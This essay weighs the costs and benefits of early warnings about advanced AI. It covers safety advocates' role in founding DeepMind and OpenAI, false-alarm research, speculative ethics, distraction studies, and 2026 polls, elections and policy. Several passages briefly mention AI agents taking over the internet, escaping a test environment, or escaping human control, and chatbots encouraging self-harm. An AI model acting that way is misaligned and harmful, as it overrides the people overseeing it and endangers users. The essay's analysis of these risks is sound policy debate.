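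Safety norms can also form before useful safety research is possible. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the safety of models that weak was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet his company, Anthropic, wrote its safety policy for those models that year, and parts of it became law. People could agree to test for dangerous abilities before any model had them, but they couldn't know in 2023 whether a company would keep its promise to pause when the tests began to matter, and Anthropic did not keep its promise.

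Embedded evaluators may have less time to become a norm. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a duty to admit evaluators takes as long to become law as the framework did, it will come into force around the end of 2028. The FRONTIER Act could bring something similar sooner if Congress passes it. In September 2026 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

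## What talking early can cost

A warning such as Amodei's can do harm even if the speaker is sincere. If people believe that AI will soon be able to take over the internet, some of them may want to own that AI. If nothing happens by the date he gave, they may ignore the next warning. Ethicists and legislators may plan for a machine that never appears, or neglect harm that AI already does. Critics have raised all four objections to early talk about AI safety, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

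### Warnings that helped start the race

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, but he also helped one of its leading developers get funding. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a small London company trying to build AGI, to the investor Peter Thiel. *DoomsdAI*, a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky reprinted by DT Next, reports that Thiel became the company's first major investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. TIME reports that Shane Legg, one of the founders, acknowledges enormous risks from very powerful AI but thinks people can get it right.

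A question on the forum LessWrong, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists other links between safety advocates and developers, including Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI and FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic. It also includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a major funder of AI safety. His fund invested in DeepMind only in later rounds, not at the seed stage as the list says, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

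OpenAI grew partly out of fear of Google's DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was "almost definitely not". Since he thought it would happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Musk was more frightened. Two other founders said he thought DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

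The fear soon led to a bidding war. Musk thought a budget of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told his partners to announce $1 billion. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers for OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February Musk was writing that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

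In early 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), and might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman also called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", as DT Next notes. The praise may have been partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense, since he had said on a podcast that he cried after OpenAI was founded.

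Altman can speak to his own motives, but he can't know what would have happened without the warnings. He also had a reason to credit them, because doing so makes his best-known critic share the responsibility. His other recollections suggest that small influences mattered. He told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. Barchart quotes him saying that he came very close to not starting OpenAI and that the decision was "coin flippy" for much of 2015. But if the decision was that close, Musk's money or one researcher's agreement to join could have settled it as easily as Yudkowsky's essays.

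Most of the technology would have existed without OpenAI. Neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017 for reasons unrelated to safety. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, while Google kept a similar chatbot from the general public. The warnings may therefore have brought the race forward by some years, but they can hardly have caused all of it. Nobody can measure their effect, because we can't observe how the decade would have gone without them.

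Altman's reasoning in 2015 relied on AI being inevitable. If he was right, the warnings that led to OpenAI did little harm, because someone else would have built much the same thing. If he was wrong, they helped persuade people who might have stayed out to start a second AGI project and compete with the first. Either way, people who warn about AGI also give ambitious listeners a reason to want it. OpenAI's founders accepted the claim that AGI would bring enormous power more readily than the claim that nobody knew how to control it.

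The same warnings also made the founders think about safety, and gave OpenAI a reason for restraint before it had anything dangerous to release. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement", and planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that giving the technology away could increase the danger, and sent him a post by Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, although sharing the science was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

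### Alarms that don't come true

The second objection is that people stop listening after too many false alarms. Weather forecasters have worried about this for decades, and some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings. In the United States, about three-quarters of them are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area during the warning.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. More people died in places with a higher rate of recent false alarms, even after allowing for the tornado's strength and the number of people in its path. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. How early the warning came had an effect of about the same size.

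Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, though their beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. In four surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people said they would protect themselves. Respondents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) similarly found that needless hurricane evacuations in South Carolina had little effect on whether residents left the next time.

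Hospitals are a clearer case because the same people hear alarms all day. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly to a monitor after a series of alarms that had needed no action. On the general ward, 99% of alarms needed no action.

This evidence applies only partly to AI. A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, and everyone can then see whether it was right. Many warnings about AI have no date, so they are never clearly proved wrong. Yudkowsky used to predict when superhuman AI would arrive but now refuses to, and told his *New York Times* interviewer that people should "stop making up these numbers". But a warning without a date is harder to plan around. Amodei's warning of 6 to 12 months is more useful for planning but easier to discredit.

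Tornado warnings also come from one official service with a public record, whereas anyone can warn about AI. If a well-known person predicts a date and nothing happens by then, listeners may also trust other people who warn about AI less, including some who never believed the date. Acting on an AI warning may also require much more than spending an hour in a cellar. People who have already given up a lot for what looks like a false alarm will probably be quicker to ignore the next one.

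A successful warning can look like a false alarm too. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing programs that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Some of it had been exaggerated, since countries that did much less work also had few serious failures. But programmers had also found and fixed real faults, and most people had no way to tell how much the repairs had mattered. If developers prevent an AI disaster, the public will have the same difficulty judging how much their work mattered.

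In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that false alarms are acceptable when the possible harm is great enough. An emergency department tries to send home as few heart-attack patients as it can, so it examines many people who turn out to be healthy. A criminal court, by contrast, lets some guilty people go so as to convict fewer innocent ones. Price thinks we should treat AI risk the way the emergency department treats possible heart attacks. He takes commercial aviation as a rough guide to acceptable risk. Three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day is about one in 12 million, and he would want the chance of a disaster that threatened humanity to be no higher than that.

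This comparison leaves out what the hospital study measured. The patients in an emergency department don't lose faith in doctors because someone else's chest pain was harmless, but the staff who hear the alarms can become slower. An invented example shows how to include the lost trust. Suppose a danger may arrive early, with probability p, and an equally bad one will certainly arrive later. A warning given now helps if the early danger is real. If it isn't, a share d of the people who would have acted on the later warning will ignore it. Warning now does more good than harm if

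p > (1 − p) × d, or p > d / (1 + d)

The early danger has to be at least 20% likely to justify a warning if a false alarm would lose a quarter of the later audience, but only about 5% likely if it would lose one person in twenty. The tornado studies don't measure this loss for AI, but their mixed results make it hard to believe that a single false alarm would lose nearly everyone, though a long series of them might.

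An experiment with road-salting decisions suggests that warnings keep more people's trust when they include probabilities. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) gave volunteers forecasts of icy roads and advice on whether to treat them. Volunteers followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but a modest reduction in false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing did more to improve both trust and decisions. Someone who sincerely says there is a 10% chance of disaster within five years has not raised a false alarm if those years pass safely, though newspapers may not report the probability.

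### When an "if" turns into a fact

Public warnings usually simplify a longer argument, which can have its own flaws. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described one such flaw in "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics", an article about nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. He objected to sentences that begin with a possible invention and end with a duty to act. For example, someone might write, "If implants let people control machines by thought, then we must decide now who may have them." The writer starts with a guess and then, without giving any new evidence, treats it as a fact that demands an immediate response.

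Long arguments make this mistake easier to make. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance. A reader who accepts each step as likely may treat the whole scenario as likely too. Nordmann also thought that imagined inventions were using up ethicists' limited time and concern.

Public debate about nanotechnology focused on self-copying robots while companies were already selling sunscreens and coatings that contained nanoparticles. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had described tiny machines that might copy themselves until they consumed the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. They wanted more research on whether loose nanoparticles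 of the sort used in these products could be toxic.

Rebecca Roache, then at Oxford, replied in the same journal in 2008 with "Ethics, Speculation, and Values". She argued that if ethicists discussed only likely developments, scientists and the public would be unprepared for unlikely ones. People also need to think about an invention before it exists to decide whether they want it. On this view, the likelihood of a scenario and its stakes are both reasons to discuss it. Roache's argument doesn't justify the bad inference that Nordmann described, though, since a person can discuss an unlikely invention and still keep track of how unlikely it is.

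Philosophers who work on AI have since tried to set limits on this speculation, which they often call anticipatory ethics. They keep to machines that could plausibly develop from existing ones, in a society organised roughly like today's. They look for features that would make particular harms more likely, without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out whole tasks for people could give more power to the large companies whose platforms they run on. Designers can address that risk now, even if nobody knows how popular agents will become.

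The best example for defenders of anticipatory ethics is discrimination by machine-learning programs. Researchers showed early on that carelessly trained programs would treat some groups worse, and developers changed or withdrew several of them. The harm so far seems smaller than the early literature might have led a reader to expect, and the defenders give the warnings much of the credit. They may be right, but slow adoption would also have kept the harm down, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings helped, as with the year 2000 problem.

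How strongly Nordmann's objection applies to advanced AI depends on how much that AI, and the society it arrives in, differ from today's. If developers build it much like present models and society has changed little, ethicists have something to reason from. If it comes from an unknown design decades from now, they have very little, and the objection is strong. AI agents, once hypothetical, are already in the news. In 2007, a discussion of agents breaking into other companies' computers would have been pure speculation.

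Some writers also overstate the "then" half of the if-then sentence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one example. It leaves open whether anyone will build the machine, since they want a treaty to prevent that. But it presents everyone's death as certain once the machine exists, regardless of who builds it or what safeguards they have by then. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this at length, and it needs much more support than the claim that such a machine would be very dangerous.

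### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

Nordmann's complaint about wasted concern returned in 2023, this time about AI instead of nanotechnology. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and company heads signed it. The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent.

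Lazar and his co-authors expected a person using AI to do serious damage long before a machine did so on its own. They noted that many of the signatories ran AI companies and had proposed rules that would strengthen their own position. They argued that the signatories should have shut down their data centres at once if they thought extinction was close, and that if they thought it was a long way off, people should deal first with inequality and the loss of freedom. They saw little reason to trust a society to handle future dangers if it wouldn't work on present ones. They still wanted institutions that could address new risks as people learned more, so they mainly disagreed about the order of priorities.

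Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain the mechanism more fully in the magazine *Noema*. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one thing can't go to another. People also focus on what others focus on, so a dramatic subject can draw in a whole field. Rules for distant dangers might even make present ones worse. For example, restricting the open release of models to stop a future machine from escaping might make it harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with the largest companies.

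Richards and colleagues compared AI with an asteroid strike, as Russell had, but drew the opposite lesson. They wrote that an asteroid could end humanity, but that people sensibly spend little on preventing a strike because it is so unlikely. Even that little spending has helped astronomers find more than 90% of the nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide, none of which is due to hit Earth in the next century. This supports modest early work on AI, which Richards and colleagues also accept, better than it supports neglecting AI risk or treating it as a global emergency.

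Other institutions repeated the charge. Price quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that compared talk of AI doom to "a magician's sleight of hand" and said it helped technology companies. Members of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the same Lords said they couldn't rule out a catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning signs.

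Yudkowsky has answered the charge with another story from nuclear history. In the 1920s, young women who painted watch dials with radium developed radiation poisoning. He told the *New York Times* that asking him to concentrate on present harms was like asking Leo Szilard to have spent all his time on these women instead of nuclear weapons. The reply works as a defence of one person's choice of subject, but it doesn't address Richards's concern about what happens when everyone chooses the same one.

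For two years the argument went on with little evidence of how the warnings affected people's concern. Then Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines with short introductions, and the rest read none. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in how they were written. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Later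 participants also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. It rose less in the third, and that rise might have been due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs more likely than a catastrophe.

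In the second experiment, the existential headlines did seem to distract people from immediate harms. Those who had read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of that many tests should appear significant at the usual 5% level even if there are no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. The third and largest experiment showed a small rise of 0.11 points instead. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

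This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or their jobs. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". But Richards and colleagues had written mostly about laws, research and money, and a survey can't show what happens to those. Participants could give every danger the highest rating, but legislatures, funders and editors have to choose because their time, money and space are limited. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines immediately after people read them, and months of coverage might have a different effect.

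A test of the effect on institutions would have to compare bills, grants and news stories on present harms before and after a surge of talk about extinction, and account for everything else that changed. That would be difficult for 2023, because ChatGPT's release drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once. California's example shows that lawmakers can address both present harms and extreme risks, though a single case proves little. In the autumn of 2025 the state passed a law on frontier AI and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots, after reports that some chatbots had encouraged young people to harm themselves.

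Talk of extinction may not hold attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that existential warnings had not produced lasting public action. Concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaign and policy groups with an interest in finding better messages, but the result fits what Hoes and Gilardi's participants already worried about. Campaigners who want early action on advanced AI may therefore gain more by talking about present harms than by warning of extinction.

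### What the objections count against

False alarms do the most damage in public discussion, because the public mostly hears the conclusion and a date, without the reasoning or the probability. Researchers can work on a problem for ten years without claiming that it is urgent, and if it never arises, they have wasted their time but haven't lost other people's trust. A norm that depends on a test result can avoid the problem almost entirely, because nobody has raised a false alarm if a model doesn't reach a dangerous threshold in a developer's safety framework.

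The danger of speeding up AI is greatest when the audience is small, rich and technically able. Thiel, Musk and Altman were that kind of audience, and a television programme about killer robots for the general public would have taught them little about how to start an AI company. Technical research carries some of the same danger when it makes models more useful, as RLHF did. Rules about testing or reporting give people little reason to build AGI, although a developer can use its good reputation for safety to recruit people who would otherwise stay away.

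Nordmann's objection matters most for research and rules that depend on the details of a machine's design. A general warning that powerful machines may be hard to control can still apply if the design changes, but a safeguard or legal threshold written for the wrong machine may be useless, or get in the way as premature rules do. His objection is a reason for people who start early to prefer work that would be useful even if the imagined machine is never built, such as better tests of the models already in use.

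Distraction is mainly a problem for norms that need legislation and research that needs grants, because legislatures have a fixed amount of time and funders a fixed amount of money. Given the survey evidence, it is a weak objection to public discussion. A rule that covers both present and future harms avoids much of the conflict. If companies have to report serious incidents, for example, officials will learn about chatbots that harm users now and about any agent that later escapes its test environment.

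## Whether the discussion is already under way

Some people agree that advanced AI deserves early attention but think it already gets plenty. They say that researchers are working on safety, the public is debating it, and companies and governments are acting. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Even if all three are true, the effort may still be too small or too late.

### From Dietterich and Horvitz to the White House

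In October 2015 *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published "Rise of Concerns about AI" by Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI's 2009 panel. They wanted researchers to keep studying how people might lose control of intelligent machines, even if the risk seemed very small and far off. But they thought it more important to work on nearer problems such as software errors, cyberattacks and machines that follow instructions too literally. Horvitz had already paid for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. A reader could reasonably conclude that researchers were already studying the long-term question and that most new effort should go to nearer problems.

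That May, Scott Alexander had answered the writer Ramez Naam, who had listed AI researchers with little fear of superintelligence. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists eminent professors and industry scientists who were concerned, and adds that leading researchers had raised the danger "from the very beginning". Alexander found that sceptics and believers wanted much the same thing, which was for a few bright people to start on the problem without any panic or ban.

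Oren Etzioni, who later proposed the canaries, was more combative. In his 2016 MIT Technology Review article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, he blamed Nick Bostrom's book for a run of alarming headlines. He had asked AAAI fellows when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the experts saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

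Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the book was influential because it explained why superintelligence might be dangerous and why people should prepare well in advance, and that Etzioni had missed this. Etzioni's headline was about a threat, but his survey asked when researchers expected superintelligence, and a researcher who expected it in 30 years had to tick "more than 25 years" however worried she was. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, Dafoe and Russell also found that Etzioni's results were similar to those of an earlier survey Bostrom had used. Etzioni responded constructively and apologised.

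Etzioni accepted some early thinking, telling Inverse that harmful AI was a reasonable subject over 50 or 100 years. The 80 fellows have so far been right that superintelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years. But he didn't estimate how long the safety work would take, either here or in his later discussion of the canaries.

The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* describes the White House's approach to AI in 2026 as light-touch and self-regulatory. This approach assumes that companies will look after safety without new laws.

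### How many researchers and how much money

Researchers are already working on AI safety. In "AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025", Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If the two counts are comparable, the field grew by about 40% a year.

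McAleese worked from a list of organisations, so he probably missed some university researchers who study the same problems under another name. Safety work is also hard to separate from ordinary product work, as RLHF showed. The 2023 survey that gave the date of 2047 allows a rough estimate of the size of the whole profession. Its 2,778 respondents were about 15% of the researchers contacted, which suggests that some 18,000 people had recently published at a handful of leading venues. McAleese's figure of six hundred is about 3% of that total.

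Counts of papers give a similar share. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, reported that the yearly number of AI safety papers rose 315% between 2017 and 2022, but that safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. The count included work on explaining a neural network's outputs or making it more reliable, so the share about losing control of advanced AI must have been smaller. The count also ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and the share may have changed since.

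Nobody knows what share would be enough. Suppose 1,000 researcher-years of work haven't solved the problem, and 600 researchers then spend five more years on it, bringing the total to 4,000. If the problem takes at most 10,000 researcher-years, and its difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the chance of solving it in those five years is log₁₀(4,000/1,000), or about 60%. If it could take up to a million, the chance is about 20%.

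The gap in money is much wider. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest private funder, said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over the next five months, a rate of $96 million a year. Mint reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment that year, which is more than 4,000 times that rate. The comparison exaggerates the gap because some of the equipment has nothing to do with AI, and because it leaves out safety spending by governments and other donors and the cost of the companies' own safety staff. But even if total safety spending were $1 billion, the four companies would have spent 400 times as much.

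Safety funding could grow quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. A tenth of that would pay for 26 years of safety research at Open Philanthropy's rate of spending. Finding enough good researchers might then be harder than finding the money.

### What the public thinks

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also thought the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults called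 it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Later accounts can misstate such results. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that about half the respondents thought the government's support for AI was about promoting innovation. The pollsters had found that about half wanted the government to treat innovation as a high priority, which is a preference about policy rather than a judgement of the government's motives.

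The poll shows that most Americans are uneasy, but people can agree with a pollster's statement without having thought or argued much about it. Their reasons for unease also vary. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job, perhaps to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up the film *The Terminator*. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns that year. The voters Mamo heard felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about one particular thing AI was doing.

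### AI in the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and people soon disagreed about how much AI contributed. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk, thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. Polls mostly ranked it lower, though the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Before the vote, Pew Research Center asked about each of 16 issues separately (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Other pollsters made voters choose among issues or rank them.

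| What voters told pollsters | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres were the most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% | Cato Institute |
| AI drove their vote | 1%, last on the list | Mills |
| Rank of AI and data centres among voters' issues | 10th of 11 | Cato Institute |
| AI was very important to their vote | 44%, 11th of 16 issues | Pew Research Center |
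| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (Ohio only) | 55% | Cato Institute |

These answers are consistent, because a voter can call ten issues important but only one the most important. They show that concern is widespread but seldom decides a vote. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, by Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, attributes the Republican defeat mainly to other issues. It reports that most voters called government corruption crucial to their vote, and that rising prices hurt Republicans even in strongholds such as Texas.

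Voters were much clearer about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that majorities in cities, suburbs and the countryside opposed a new data centre.

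These votes are weak evidence of a debate about advanced AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a survey of 1,000 adults that August, in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background. That doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, since Democratic candidates had campaigned on the issue and their supporters may have adopted the candidates' view.

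Two groups of donors also fought directly over AI regulation. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules. That is more than Open Philanthropy had expected to spend on technical research in its five-month programme. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen and others funded to keep regulation light, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates had safe seats and had said little about AI.

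Political spending didn't always win agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. It also spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. The spending against Bores provoked so much opposition among OpenAI's staff that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

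The winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Representative Greg Casar calls the result an "early tremor" of a larger political earthquake over AI, and Senator Ed Markey promises a great many subpoenas. Casar and Markey both had reasons to claim a mandate. For the timing argument, it may matter more that Congress gained members who already know how to draft an AI law.

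### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Well before the election, the people building AI had started asking for help in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They include Dario Amodei, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei published his own essay on pacing the frontier two months later.

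They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are asking for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now, which is a narrower request than some accounts suggest. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

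John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm creates this kind of common knowledge, and he expected AI to have no such alarm. We can't tell from the statement what the companies' many other employees think, but it makes it harder for a senior researcher to believe that colleagues would laugh at the worry.

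The letter is good evidence that discussion is under way inside the companies. It is also evidence that this discussion is not yet enough, since the signatories, who are well placed to know, state that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for slowing down.

The government's main response that autumn was the voluntary accord of 29 September. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These arrangements check each company separately, whereas the letter called for a way to slow all of them together. No law enforces the accord, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

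Earlier that month, President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and said new rules would ruin American companies while China raced ahead, according to Subimal Bhattacharjee, a policy adviser writing in the Hindustan Times. These are two different objections. A hoax would need no international response, but the danger could be real even if China won't slow down, and the international effort that the employees requested might address that problem. In the Associated Press poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. But 39% trusted neither party to do better, so the public hasn't clearly chosen an alternative.

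Other governments have talked a great deal. Bhattacharjee lists declarations by the G7, the BRICS countries and the nearly 90 countries that signed a statement in New Delhi in February 2026, but complains that they rely entirely on goodwill. In the United States, the Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two state legislative sessions. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, find little agreement on what good AI policy looks like. Safety and security is only one of the five aims they use to sort proposals, alongside national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy, so a count of AI bills is a poor measure of how much legislators are doing about safety.

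Some companies have gone further by adopting safety frameworks, which laws in California and the EU now require. But the frameworks and laws mostly oblige developers to test, report and follow their own rules. Companies and governments have acted on disclosure, but they have done much less to limit what developers may build.

### What follows if the reply is true

People are already discussing AI safety. Hawking and his co-authors complained in 2014 that there was little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes, which was fair then but no longer is. However, whether people are doing enough depends on how much work the problem needs, and whether they are in time depends on when advanced AI arrives and how long preparation takes. The figures for researchers, polls and bills don't measure any of these.

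The reply does show that one more general warning is worth less than it used to be. If eight in ten Americans already want the government to keep AI under human control, a campaign that persuaded half of the rest would change the minds of only one in ten Americans. Cotton-Barratt assumed the same diminishing returns for research. A general warning may still be useful where few people have heard one. It may also be useful if it makes AI a higher priority for voters, most of whom agree with the warning but vote based on prices.

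Specific work may become more valuable as public concern grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Congress will want to pass a serious AI law, and that a hastily drafted law has a 20% chance of working while a carefully drafted one has a 60% chance. Preparing the careful draft then raises the chance of a working law by 4 percentage points, from 2% to 6%. If public concern raises the chance that Congress wants to act to 40%, the same draft adds 16 points. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a result needs both willingness and preparation.

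Drafting a bill early is less useful if many other people are drafting the same one. Legislators already have more than a thousand bills to read, so another on a crowded subject may add nothing. A tested method for checking whether a company has paused its training would be more useful, because the employees' letter suggests that nobody has one.

### Asbestos and CFCs

People can discuss a danger for decades before they deal with it. The European Environment Agency collected 14 cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). One of the worst is asbestos, a mineral used for insulation and fireproofing. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm its dust did to workers. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers who had handled it. In 1930 a study for the British government found widespread lung disease among asbestos workers. Parliament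 approved dust controls the next year, but they covered only part of the industry and inspectors enforced them poorly.

In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer. Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning. At almost any time between the warning and the ban, an official could have truthfully said that experts were already studying the danger. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to another cancer was plausible but unproven, would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims there.

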